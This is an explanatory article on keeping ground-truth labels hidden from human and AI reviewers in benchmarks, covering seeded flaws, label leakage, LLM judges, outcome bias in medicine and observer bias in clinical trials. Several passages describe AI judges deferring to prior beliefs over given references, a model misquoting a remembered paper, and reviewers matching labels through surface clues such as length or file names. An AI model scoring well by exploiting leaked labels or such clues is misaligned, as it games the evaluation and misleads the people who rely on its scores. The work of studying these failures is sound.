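# Keeping ground-truth labels hidden from reviewers in benchmarks

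## What is kept apart, and from whom?

A reviewer benchmark is a set of test cases for measuring how well a reviewer, human or AI, tells a sound study, claim or result from an unsound one. The people who built the benchmark record an answer for each case, called the ground-truth label, and hide it from the reviewer, who has to reach a verdict from the facts of the case. Withholding information that could bias a judgement is called blinding, and medicine, forensic science and physics used it long before anyone tested AI systems this way. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes peer review by large language models as running at production scale, with the methods for evaluating it lagging behind.

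### One case, from construction to score

Four roles recur in these benchmarks. The study under review is what is judged. An investigator builds or runs the benchmark and has access to its labels. The reviewer, a person or an AI model, reads a case and gives a verdict on it. The scorer compares that verdict with the label. The scorer may be a person, a short program or an LLM judge, which is a large language model that assesses outputs, claims or studies.

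In an invented example, a machine-learning study reports that a new method beats an established one, the baseline. The researchers first tuned both methods, running each under various settings and keeping the best result. They gave the new method 50 tuning runs and the baseline 5. The investigators' label is "invalid, unequal tuning".

A simple calculation shows why they call it invalid. Suppose the two methods are equally good and every run's score is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the 55 runs is then equally likely to be the best, so the best run belongs to the new method with probability 50/55, about 91%. The study would probably have reported a win even if the new method were no better.

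Real research has this problem too. Wen, Hall and Ma (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025) re-examined claims that newer training algorithms for language models are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. The speedup was smaller against a well-tuned AdamW and fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They attribute the inflated claims to unequal tuning and to limited or misleading evaluation set-ups, so tuning may not account for the whole gap.

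To run the invented case through the benchmark, the investigators record its label and send the reviewer a review packet, which is everything the reviewer receives about the case. Here the packet contains a description of both methods, the two run counts and the results. The reviewer returns a verdict, and the scorer compares it with the label. "Invalid, the baseline was barely tuned" is a match. "Invalid, the test set was too small" gives the right verdict for the wrong reason, and the investigators need to decide beforehand whether that earns credit.

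Investigators often know the correct answer because they planted the error themselves. For example, they might take a study that gave both methods 50 runs and change the baseline's figure to 5. The change is a seeded flaw, and the unaltered study is its clean control. Zubeldia and colleagues did this with 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, normally with four errors per copy, and kept one copy clean, for a total of 357 planted errors. Reviewers read the copies without seeing the record of changes. A panel of three language models then received each review with that record and decided by majority which errors the reviewer had caught. The team used the clean copies to measure the rate of false alarms. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini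 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%, a comparison that would mean little if either model had seen the record.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) uses 100 planted errors in 10 psychology papers as its standard because human peer review varies too much in quality to serve as one. The first batch of errors was so basic that current models found nearly all of them, and making harder ones required deleting text as well as altering it.

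Investigators can also collect errors that nobody planted. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a benchmark called SPOT, whose labels are 91 errors that authors had acknowledged in 83 manuscripts. An expert check later found a real mistake in units that was not among the 91. A reviewer who reported it would have lost marks for a false alarm. A label is therefore the investigators' recorded answer, which can be incomplete or wrong.

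### Facts and labels

The investigators' records on the tuning case might hold these entries:

| Entry | Does the reviewer see it? |
|---|---|
| The new method scored higher than the baseline | Yes |
| The new method had 50 tuning runs | Yes |
| The baseline had 5 tuning runs | Yes |
| Unequal tuning makes this comparison invalid | No |
| The investigators cut the baseline's runs from 50 to 5 | No |

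The two run counts are visible facts about the case, which the reviewer may see and must reason from. "Unequal tuning makes this invalid" is the validity label, which records the answer and the reason for it. The note about the cut is also true, but it describes how the investigators made the case and reveals the answer. Some fields are harder to sort. A fair first guess is that the packet should include whatever an honest write-up of the study would state. The rest stays in a separate record under the same case number.

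"50 runs against 5" nearly gives away the label, but only to a reader who knows how tuning affects a comparison, which is the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test. Without the counts, even an excellent reviewer could only guess. The counts also don't settle the label, since someone could accept both numbers and still defend the study, perhaps because earlier work had already found good settings for the baseline.

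People can agree on such facts but disagree about the label. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. Each pair contains a design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one planted flaw. One category of flaw, "unfair comparison", covers extra tuning for one side. They asked people with graduate training in the field to check 210 pairs, and the checkers declined to endorse 44. In most of these, the checkers agreed that the edit had changed the method but disagreed that it had made the experiment clearly worse.

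*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, includes a case similar to the tuning one. Waks and Glocker wrote eight pairs of study packages, with one sound and one faulty package in each pair. In one faulty package, the methods under comparison had mismatched random seeds, budgets and stopping rules. Eighteen language models read this package without seeing its sound partner or being told the name of the fault, and seventeen flagged it. The result is weaker than it sounds because it concerns a single package and because the instructions listed unequal treatment of the compared methods among the defects to look for, so the models only had to notice that this package broke a rule they had been given.

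### Measuring, checking, grading

Investigators put people and models in front of benchmark cases for different purposes, and what they must hide depends on the purpose.

A benchmark meant to measure a reviewer's skill hides the whole label from the reviewer, including the reason for it, the record of the edit and, where cases come in pairs, which one is the original. In the main test of *Tampered ML*, the model sees a short research context and two designs, and must pick the sounder one. It sees each pair in both orders and earns credit only if it picks correctly both times. Claude Opus 5 did so on 77.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The type of flaw is also part of the label. On a harder subset, Ebadian and colleagues told two models that one design contained a flaw, and accuracy rose. It rose further when they also named the type of flaw.

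Sometimes the label is in doubt, and the reviewer's job is to help make or check it. The investigators then have only a proposed answer, and a reviewer who sees it first may simply go along with it. Ebadian and colleagues had human reviewers choose between the two designs, then revealed the intended flaw and asked whether it was real. They warn against treating those first choices as a measure of human skill, because the exercise was meant to audit the labels.

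The verdicts of the reviewers under test can also bias a label check. Suppose an AI reviewer agrees with 80 of 100 labels. If investigators re-examine only the 20 disputed labels and correct 5 that were wrong, the reviewer's accuracy rises to 85%. Some of the other 80 labels may also be wrong, with the reviewer making the same mistake, but nobody checks those, so the accuracy figure can only go up. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers reading plausible but faulty software patches, calls this practice discrepant analysis. The study instead checked every label, disputed or not, against written rules fixed before rescoring. Anyone who checks labels this way should not see the tested reviewer's answers.

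Unlike a reviewer, a grader applying an answer key must see the label. Without the key, the grader becomes a second reviewer, and the score measures how often two reviewers agree. The usual failure is that the grader has the key but does not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false one. A model that followed its instructions would have graded as accurately as before. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% accuracy to 49.8%, because it tended to rely on its prior beliefs. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the weakness may matter less with newer graders, although Lee and colleagues found no steady improvement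 with model size. In the tuning case, a grader like GPT-4o that treated 5 runs as plenty might mark a correct review wrong.

The grader does not need to know who wrote the review. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists information about an author among the irrelevant factors that earlier research found to shift LLM judges' verdicts.

One model can fill more than one of these roles. Claude Opus 4.7 took the *Tampered ML* test without the flaw descriptions. In separate runs, Ebadian and colleagues gave it the descriptions and used it to decide whether a model that had chosen correctly in only one of the two orders had spotted the planted flaw. The separation therefore has to be maintained for each task by controlling what the model receives.

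### When a score is valid

The validity label, which concerns the study under review, is easy to confuse with the validity of a benchmark score. A score is valid when it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, where validity is "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores". The same score can therefore be valid for one conclusion and not for another. In the paper's example, an AI system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also do linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

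Suppose a reviewer matches the label on 80 of 100 cases like the tuning one. Establishing that score takes little more than correct counting. To conclude that the reviewer can recognise an unfair comparison, we also need evidence that it reached its answers through things like the run counts. If the packets for invalid studies all happened to be shorter than the others, a reviewer could have scored 80 by length, and the score would be accurate without showing that it can recognise an unfair comparison.

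This can happen even when the labels are correct. Chen and colleagues took five public sets of labels used to check LLM judges and tried to predict the labels from surface form alone. Given the items in pairs, as the judges would see them, they correctly predicted between 55% and 67% of the labels. Agreement with the labels is therefore not enough to show that a judge assessed the intended quality, though this result does not prove that any particular judge relied on surface form.

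### Leakage and contamination

Label leakage occurs when the label, or a clue to it, reaches the reviewer by any route other than the merits of the case. The investigators' note about the cut from 50 runs to 5, if left in the packet, would reveal the label outright. A difference in length between valid and invalid cases would be a clue. Training-data contamination is a different problem, in which a model has already seen the test items during training. A human reviewer who had read the benchmark's answers a year earlier would present much the same problem.

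Training contamination and visible tampering have different remedies. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers from two days, 22 April and 15 July 2026, both later than the knowledge cut-off of every model in the study. No model could have learned those papers in training, but a planted sentence could still read oddly beside its neighbours. Ebadian and colleagues checked separately for unnatural prose and other signs of tampering, and discarded pairs they could not repair. They also put a canary string, a distinctive run of characters, in the released files to help investigators detect later whether a model had trained on them.

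That string cannot help with the source papers, which appeared at conferences from 2024 to 2026 and which some of the models may well have been trained on. In the tuning case, a model that had memorized the original study, with its 50 runs on each side, could pick out the altered figure without understanding why it matters. Supposed memories can also lead to wrong answers. In one explanation that Ebadian and colleagues reproduce, a model wrote that it now recalled the original paper, misquoted it, and chose the flawed design because it matched the misquotation.

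## Does knowing the label change a reviewer's judgement?

A reviewer who has seen the label can reach the right verdict with very little skill, most simply by copying the label. In the tuning case, the reviewer finds a stray note reading "invalid, unequal tuning" and repeats it without looking at the run counts. If the investigators attached the same note by mistake to the clean control, where both methods had 50 runs, a reviewer who copied it would call that study invalid too.

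A label can also bias how a reviewer reads an ambiguous fact. Suppose the packet adds that the baseline's settings "followed earlier work". A reviewer without the label might accept this as a reason 5 runs were enough. One who knows that the investigators consider the study invalid is more likely to treat it as an excuse. Both can quote the packet accurately to support their verdicts. A false label on the clean control should have less of this effect, since equal run counts leave little to interpret.

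The label may also make the reviewer search for longer. If the run counts appear only in an appendix, a reviewer who knows that the study has a flaw keeps reading until they find something, while one who doesn't know may stop at the end of the main text. If a single reading catches this flaw 40% of the time and readings are independent, three readings catch it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The reviewer has found the flaw and can explain it, but would miss it more often in ordinary use, where nobody says which studies are faulty. Extra readings also produce more mistaken objections to sound studies. If each reading has a 10% chance of producing one, three readings produce at least one 27% of the time.

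When the label is correct, reviewers can reach the same verdict by copying it, by letting it bias their reading, or by searching longer because of it, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show which of these happened. Investigators could learn more by giving some reviewers false labels. A reviewer who copies would repeat the false label in every case, while one whose reading is biased would follow it mainly in borderline cases. A reviewer who searches longer would tend to report real flaws that the label didn't mention. Most of the research on people measures some mixture of these effects.

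### People who know how a case turned out

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by a result the decision-maker could not have known. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to overestimate, after an event, how foreseeable it was. Researchers who study medical judgement have often told doctors how a patient fared and then asked them to rate the care.

An outcome can be legitimate evidence, however. If a patient dies after apparently routine treatment, a reader may reasonably suspect that the write-up left something out. Baron and Hershey (1988) therefore made sure their subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The subjects, who read about medical decisions and monetary gambles, still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Those who were asked about it felt that they should not take outcomes into account, but they did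 so anyway. Baron and Hershey think outcomes affect the ratings partly by making the arguments for one side stand out more. This is similar to the tilted reading in the tuning case, and it suggests that telling a reviewer to ignore a label may not be enough.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether knowing the outcome changes experts' judgements. They took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient, either temporarily or permanently, and wrote a second version of each that changed only the outcome, replacing it with a plausible one of the opposite severity. They then asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge whether the care was appropriate. Each pair of cases resembles a seeded flaw and its clean control, except that the detail the researchers changed should not affect the verdict. Because the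 care is the same in both versions, a consistent difference between the ratings must come from the outcome.

A more recent experiment at Erasmus Medical Center used this kind of pairing with people who train general practitioners. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors each read six descriptions of a trainee's diagnostic decisions. The diagnoses were ambiguous, and the two versions of each description differed only in the final sentence, which gave a good or a bad outcome. Supervisors gave an average score of 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, on a ten-point scale where 5 or below means insufficient.

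The supervisors' written feedback changed as well. They made an average of 2.35 negative points about decisions that turned out badly and 1.80 about the same decisions when they turned out well. After a bad outcome, they may have read ambiguous steps less charitably or looked harder for mistakes, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Most of the feedback concerned the trainee's process, so someone reading it might not have guessed that the outcome had affected the score. An AI reviewer that had seen a label could likewise give relevant reasons that don't reveal the label's influence.

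Knowing the outcome does not always change a reviewer's judgement. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* describes a survey of 191 clinicians, mostly emergency physicians, who rated care in four cases. In three of them, ratings were significantly lower when the outcome was bad. In the fourth, a headache case that the researchers had designed as an example of excellent care, ratings were similar whatever the outcome. This fits the idea that outcomes mainly affect how people read ambiguous facts, because excellent care leaves less to dispute. But this was only one case, and something else about it could explain the result.

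A commentary on PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, discusses chest X-rays that might show either heart failure or pneumonia. The criteria are ambiguous, and according to the commentary, radiologists who know the patient's outcome interpret the findings differently from those who don't. The commentary recommends withholding the outcome from anyone who has to classify a possible diagnostic mistake.

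### Two assessors for the same patients

In many clinical trials, someone has to judge whether a treatment worked, for example whether a wound has healed. An unblinded assessor knows which treatment the patient received. That knowledge doesn't settle whether the wound has healed, but an assessor who hopes the new treatment works may be more likely to see healing.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and non-blinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. In most of the trials, both kinds of assessor judged every patient. The outcomes were mainly subjective, such as the severity of angina or the healing of a fracture.

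For each trial, they calculated the treatment effect as an odds ratio, once from the blinded assessments and once from the non-blinded ones. An odds ratio here is the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided the non-blinded odds ratio by the blinded one. The result averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means that non-blinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Results for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so in some trials the non-blinded assessments were less favourable to the treatment than the blinded ones.

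A few changed judgements are enough to produce a bias of this size. In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients per group, blinded assessors count 20 failures among the treated patients and 30 among the controls. The odds ratio is (20/80) ÷ (30/70), or 0.58. If non-blinded assessors move six treated patients from failure to success and change nothing else, the odds ratio drops to 0.38. That is 0.65 times the blinded figure, even though the two sets of assessors agree on 97% of patients. In the real trials, Hróbjartsson and colleagues could remove the bias by reclassifying a median of 3% of patients.

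The assessors agreed less often than in this example, with a median agreement of 78% in the 12 trials that had the data. Most of their disagreements evidently had little effect on the comparison between treatments, and the bias came from a small imbalance among them. If investigators showed the label to half of their reviewers and the two halves mostly agreed, the investigators would still need to check whether the disagreements leaned towards the label.

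Non-blinded assessors were lenient towards all patients, especially those who had received the experimental treatment. They recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups.

The team also blinded its own raters when it looked for other explanations for the bias. They rated features of the trials that might account for it, using copies of the reports with the relevant results blanked out. For instance, they checked whether the blinded assessor had worked from photographs while the unblinded one saw the patient, or whether one was a nurse and the other a physician. Every trial had at least one such difference, but these differences did not clearly affect the result. Trials with more subjective outcomes seemed to show more bias, but that pattern could easily have been due to chance.

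### When blinding seems to make no difference

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) looked for these biases on a much larger scale and did not find them. Their MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, used 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. A meta-analysis pools trials that address the same question, and the team chose meta-analyses that included both blinded and non-blinded trials so that they could compare the two.

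The comparison of blinded and unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes covered 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference between blinded and unblinded trials. Blinding patients or healthcare staff made no clear average difference either. The ratio was 0.94 for outcomes of low subjectivity, 1.05 for moderate and 1.10 for high, with wide intervals around each, so it did not fall as outcomes became more subjective. The result surprised the team, which included Hróbjartsson, the lead author of the 2012 review.

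In the 2012 review, two assessors judged largely the same patients, so differences in the patients or their treatment could not explain much of the gap. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding. For example, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of properly concealing treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for this and several other features one at a time, and the result changed little, but they could not adjust for combinations of features or for unmeasured ones.

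Such differences between trials could explain the result only if they hid an effect of blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues expected most methodological flaws to exaggerate the effect instead. But they noted that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, because the researchers have less control over whether patients follow the treatment. Those smaller benefits would offset any exaggeration by non-blinded assessors. The difference would also tend to shrink if trials were misclassified as blinded or non-blinded, or if assessors in a supposedly blinded trial worked out which treatment patients had received.

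The choice of trials could matter too. MetaBLIND had to leave out treatments for which every trial used blinding, perhaps because researchers in those fields considered it essential. The 2012 review was limited to trials with two sets of assessors, which are rare and may not be typical. More than two thirds of its trials concerned surgery or another procedure.

Chance may explain some of the conflict. The two studies' intervals overlap at an average exaggeration of between 4% and 14%, although the studies averaged over different sets of trials. Both are therefore compatible with a small typical bias and with a larger bias in particular settings. MetaBLIND had too little information to tell whether the effect of blinding varied much from trial to trial.

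Other reviews have found the same split. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) pooled four studies that compared different trials and got a ratio of 1.01 for assessor blinding. Comparisons within trials pointed to exaggerated benefits for yes-or-no outcomes, measurement scales and the time until an event. The yes-or-no figure, 0.64, came from the 2012 review, so it isn't independent confirmation. A later meta-analysis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, leaned towards exaggeration by unblinded assessors in both kinds of comparison. It rated the evidence for yes-or-no outcomes as low certainty between trials and moderate certainty within them.

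The within-trial results are better evidence that extra knowledge can change a judgement, because they compare judgements of the same patients. MetaBLIND gives good reason to doubt that this shifts a typical trial's result by anything close to 36%. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advised against using their average as a correction factor, because the direction and size of the bias in any one trial are unpredictable. Moustgaard and colleagues recommended that trials keep using blinding where feasible until someone has repeated their study.

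For a reviewer benchmark, the relevant comparison is within cases. Investigators can give an AI model the same packet in separate sessions, once with the label and once without, so they don't have to compare benchmarks that differ in many other ways. A trial assessor who knows the treatment still has to decide whether the wound has healed, whereas a reviewer who has seen the label can just repeat it. Even if blinding had no effect in clinical trials, that would not make it safe to show reviewers the labels.

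Studies of diagnostic tests come closer to the benchmark situation. They compare readings of a test, such as a scan, with a reference standard, the best available determination of who has the disease. A reader who knows the reference result is in roughly the position of a reviewer who knows the label. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined 487 such studies from 31 meta-analyses. They measured accuracy as the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it.

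This figure was 1.1 times as high in studies with single-blinded or non-blinded reading as in double-blinded studies, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.6. That is consistent with no effect, but also with a 60% exaggeration. The comparison is also imprecise because reports of 216 of the studies did not describe the blinding. In some of the single-blinded studies, the test's readers may have been blinded and only the people applying the reference standard were not. The tests also ranged from physical examinations to laboratory measurements, and a reader's expectations can have little effect on the results of some of these.

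Other design choices were more clearly associated with inflated accuracy. Studies that collected their data retrospectively had figures 1.6 times as high as those that collected it prospectively. The highest estimate, 4.9, came from only five studies, which compared severe cases with healthy people, and its interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. Rutjes and colleagues caution that a design feature is not safe to ignore just because it lacks a significant association. An earlier review, *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), listed knowing clinical information about the patient when reading a test as a documented source of bias, but found limited evidence on the bias that arises when readers know the result of the other test.

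### AI judges with and without a description of the right behaviour

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a small within-case comparison on LLM judges, whose task differed from reviewing studies. Reynolds wrote 18 items to test whether a language model can distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only process, such as a command quoted in a document. Three models answered every item, giving 54 outputs. Three judge models, one of which had also produced a third of the outputs, then labelled each output for task success, compliance with the applicable policy and other qualities.

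Each item had an "expected behaviour" field, written by Reynolds, describing how a model should respond. The judges assessed all 54 outputs once with this field visible and once with it withheld, and nothing else in their instructions changed. Reynolds compared their answers with his own labels. On policy compliance, the results were:

| Judge | Agreement, field visible | Agreement, field withheld | Violations caught, visible | Violations caught, withheld |
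|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 88.9% | 87.0% | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 70.4% | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 92.6% | 75.9% | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

A judge that called every output compliant would have scored 85.2%, because violations were rare. The large drop for Mistral Small amounts to nine of 54 outputs. Three of those were violations it caught only when it could see the field.

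The 54 outputs also provide less evidence than 54 independent ones would, because there are three for each item and a confusing item can mislead a judge on all three. Reynolds accounted for this and combined the judges in a statistical model that pulls unusually large effects towards the average. The estimated effect of showing the field was 5.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.5 to 21.6, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit, or some harm. On task success, Mistral 7B agreed slightly more often with Reynolds when the field was withheld.

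Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the judges were copying, because the field described the right response to an item and did not contain the labels. The description was the same for all three outputs, even if one model followed the policy and another broke it, so a judge still had to read each output and compare it with the description. In the tuning case, the nearest equivalent would be a note that a fair comparison gives both methods similar tuning budgets. The note would help a reviewer who had overlooked the issue, but they would still need to check the run counts.

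The judges' mistakes also make it unlikely that they were simply copying. Reynolds had labelled 11 outputs as partial successes. With the field visible, two judges identified none of these and the third identified two. A judge with access to the actual labels could have got all 11 right by copying them.

Reynolds wrote the items, the descriptions and the labels, and he calls the labels provisional. Seeing a description could therefore bring a judge closer to his view of an item without making the judgement more accurate. The judges were also small models that he ran locally, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

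Other experiments suggest that models often give too little weight to what they are told. Reynolds cites a 2026 benchmark by Alloula and colleagues in which LLM judges received altered definitions of what counts as safe. Applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only 5% on average. When the researchers presented the same task as neutral classification, the judges became more than twice as responsive. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o often relied on its own beliefs when marking answers against a false reference. How far a model would follow a leaked label may therefore depend on the model, whether it already agrees with the label, and how the packet presents it.

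*Tampered ML* provides the closest evidence of how knowing that a flaw exists affects a reviewer. Models became more accurate when given hints, first that one design was flawed and then what type of flaw it had. Neither hint revealed which design was flawed, so the models had no answer to copy. They may have searched more thoroughly or interpreted the same details differently, but accuracy alone can't show which.

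## How can a hidden label show through the visible material?

Deleting the label from a review packet does not always hide it. In the tuning case, the investigators might delete the label "invalid, unequal tuning" and the note about the cut from 50 runs to 5, but then send the reviewer a file called "tuning_07_edited". They might also leave a gap in the methods section where they removed a sentence. Neither clue has anything to do with whether the comparison was fair, but a reviewer could use either one to guess the label.

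### Where the clues come from

File names and case numbers are the simplest way for a label to leak. If investigators number the sound studies 1 to 50 and the altered ones 51 to 100, a reviewer who notices the pattern can tell them apart by case number. An identifier can also remain inside the material. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, audited benchmarks for encrypted traffic classification, where a program tries to work out which application or website an internet connection belongs to without reading its contents. The creators of one benchmark, CipherSpectrum, took their labels from the server name sent when a connection opens, and they left that name in the released files. A fixed rule using only the name reached 95.1% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each label. Guessing among the 41 labels would give 2.4%. In another benchmark, using the hardware address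 of a network device gave 44.4%, compared with 5% for guessing. These figures measure how much the fields reveal about the labels, and don't show that any trained classifier relied on them.

The order of cases can reveal their labels when a reviewer judges several in one session. If sound and flawed studies alternate, a reviewer who is sure about one can work out all the others. An AI model that gets each packet in a fresh session can't see the order, unless the case numbers record it. Grouping cases by type can also reveal labels. When Chen and colleagues asked people to compare original and edited claims, they mixed edits meant to change a claim's strength or scope with edits meant to preserve both. An annotator who could tell the two groups apart would have known the expected answer for the second group without reading the edits.

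A reviewer who sees both the flawed and clean versions of a study, and recognises them as a pair, can compare them to see where the seeded flaw is. The two may be identical except for one number. With all four versions of a paper from Zubeldia and colleagues' test, a reviewer who knew no astrophysics could find many of the planted errors by looking for passages where one version differed from the rest.

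Editing can leave traces even in a single packet. Deletions like those in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* could make the flawed papers shorter than the sound ones. If a language model writes the flawed passages, phrases it often uses may appear only in those packets.

Finally, a label can show through information about how the investigators made an item, such as which model wrote it, which prompt they used, or when they last changed the file. A field reading "source: generated" reveals the label if the investigators generated all the invalid cases and collected the valid ones from journals.

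### Answering without reading the question

A standard test for such clues is to withhold the part of the case that a reviewer needs and see whether a simple program can still predict the label. The test comes from research on natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open.

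Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without any premises, it correctly labelled 67.0% of the test items in SNLI, a widely used dataset. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, the classifier scored between 52% and 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

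The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, they had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They often made a hypothesis false by adding a word like "nobody" or "not", and made one true by cutting words or replacing "dog" with "animal". Length therefore varied with the label. In SNLI, 60% of the true hypotheses had seven words or fewer (counting punctuation marks as words), while the median for those that might be true was nine. The instructions may have contributed, since their sample true hypothesis contained "animals" and "outdoors", both strong clues to that label.

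*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets and recommended that reports on new datasets include it.

An investigator planting a flaw is in much the same position as these crowd workers, because both know the label before they write. Using a language model to write the flaw may make the problem worse. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 false hypotheses, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set, assuming the three labels were equally common. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be less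 repetitive.

Proebsting and Poliak trained a classifier only on human-written hypotheses, and it scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than on the human-written ones. A clue can therefore help a model guess a benchmark's labels without having seen any of them, if the model has learned from material that people produced in a similar way.

### Scoring a rule that reads only length

The same test works on a reviewer benchmark. Suppose an invented one has 100 packets, half of them valid, and the investigators planted many of the flaws by deleting text. Before looking at the labels, someone writes down a rule that calls a packet invalid if it has fewer than 1,000 words. The packets turn out as follows:

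| | Under 1,000 words | 1,000 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 34 | 16 |
| Valid | 16 | 34 |

The rule correctly classifies 34 invalid packets and 34 valid ones, so it scores 68%. Random guessing would average 50 correct answers with a standard deviation of 5, and would reach 68 or more about once in 5,000 attempts. Length is therefore almost certainly related to the labels here, even though the rule uses no information about research methods.

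The right baseline for a score depends on the mix of labels. If 80 of the 100 packets were invalid, a rule that called everything invalid would score 80%, and 68% would look poor. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to allow for this. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With 68% agreement, where 50% is expected by chance, kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.36.

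The calculation also assumes that nobody adjusted the rule to fit the labels. If the investigators tried every cut-off from 500 to 2,000 words and reported the best, some cut-off would probably do fairly well by luck. They could check for this by shuffling the labels at random many times, repeating the whole search after each shuffle, and counting how often the best cut-off reached 68%.

Suppose a reviewer scores 80 on this benchmark. The total doesn't show how much the reviewer relied on length, because a skilled reviewer would get many of the 68 cases that the length rule gets right by reading them. A better check is to compare accuracy on those 68 packets with accuracy on the 32 where the rule is wrong. A reviewer with 66 correct in the first group and 14 in the second scores 97% and 44%, which suggests that its verdicts follow length. One with 54 and 26 correct has the same total but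 scores 79% and 81%, so length seems to make little difference.

Gururangan and colleagues split their test items by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled them correctly. The strongest of three language-inference models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Such a gap suggests that a model relies on clues in the hypothesis, but doesn't prove it, since the items without an obvious clue may also be harder in other ways. Removing the easy items doesn't reliably solve the problem. If investigators removed every false hypothesis containing "no", the word would become a clue that a hypothesis belongs to one of the other two groups.

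### Labels inherited from an item's origin

These clues tend to accompany what Chen and colleagues call provenance-inherited labels. Such a label depends only on how someone produced the item, and not on a reading of the item by someone who doesn't know how it was produced. If *C* is the condition under which an item was made, the label is some function *g*(*C*). For example, an investigator assigns a provenance-inherited label by marking a packet "invalid" because it came from the folder of edited studies.

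The edit that determines a case's label may also change the packet's length and wording. A reviewer can then match the label by noticing those changes, even though the label may well be correct. A seeded flaw gives a provenance-inherited label, one based only on how the case was made, unless someone who doesn't know which version is which has read the case and reached the same answer.

Chen and colleagues measure how much this matters for a set of labels by its validation power, which is how well people agree with the labels minus how well the best of a few deliberately limited programs does. If people score 0.80 on a scale like kappa and the best program scores 0.30, the validation power is 0.50, and a good judge has plenty of room to show that it understands more than surface form. If the program scores 0.75, the validation power is only 0.05, and even a judge that agrees with the labels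 as well as people do gives little evidence of that understanding.

Chen and colleagues tried to predict the hidden labels with three limited programs. The first used only the word count, the second used ten simple counts, such as digits, line breaks and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of characters. They trained each program on part of the set and scored it on the rest, keeping items from the same source document together so that recognising a document couldn't improve the score. They also repeated the process with shuffled labels to measure chance performance. They didn't tune the programs, so a better program that also relied on surface features might recover more of the labels.

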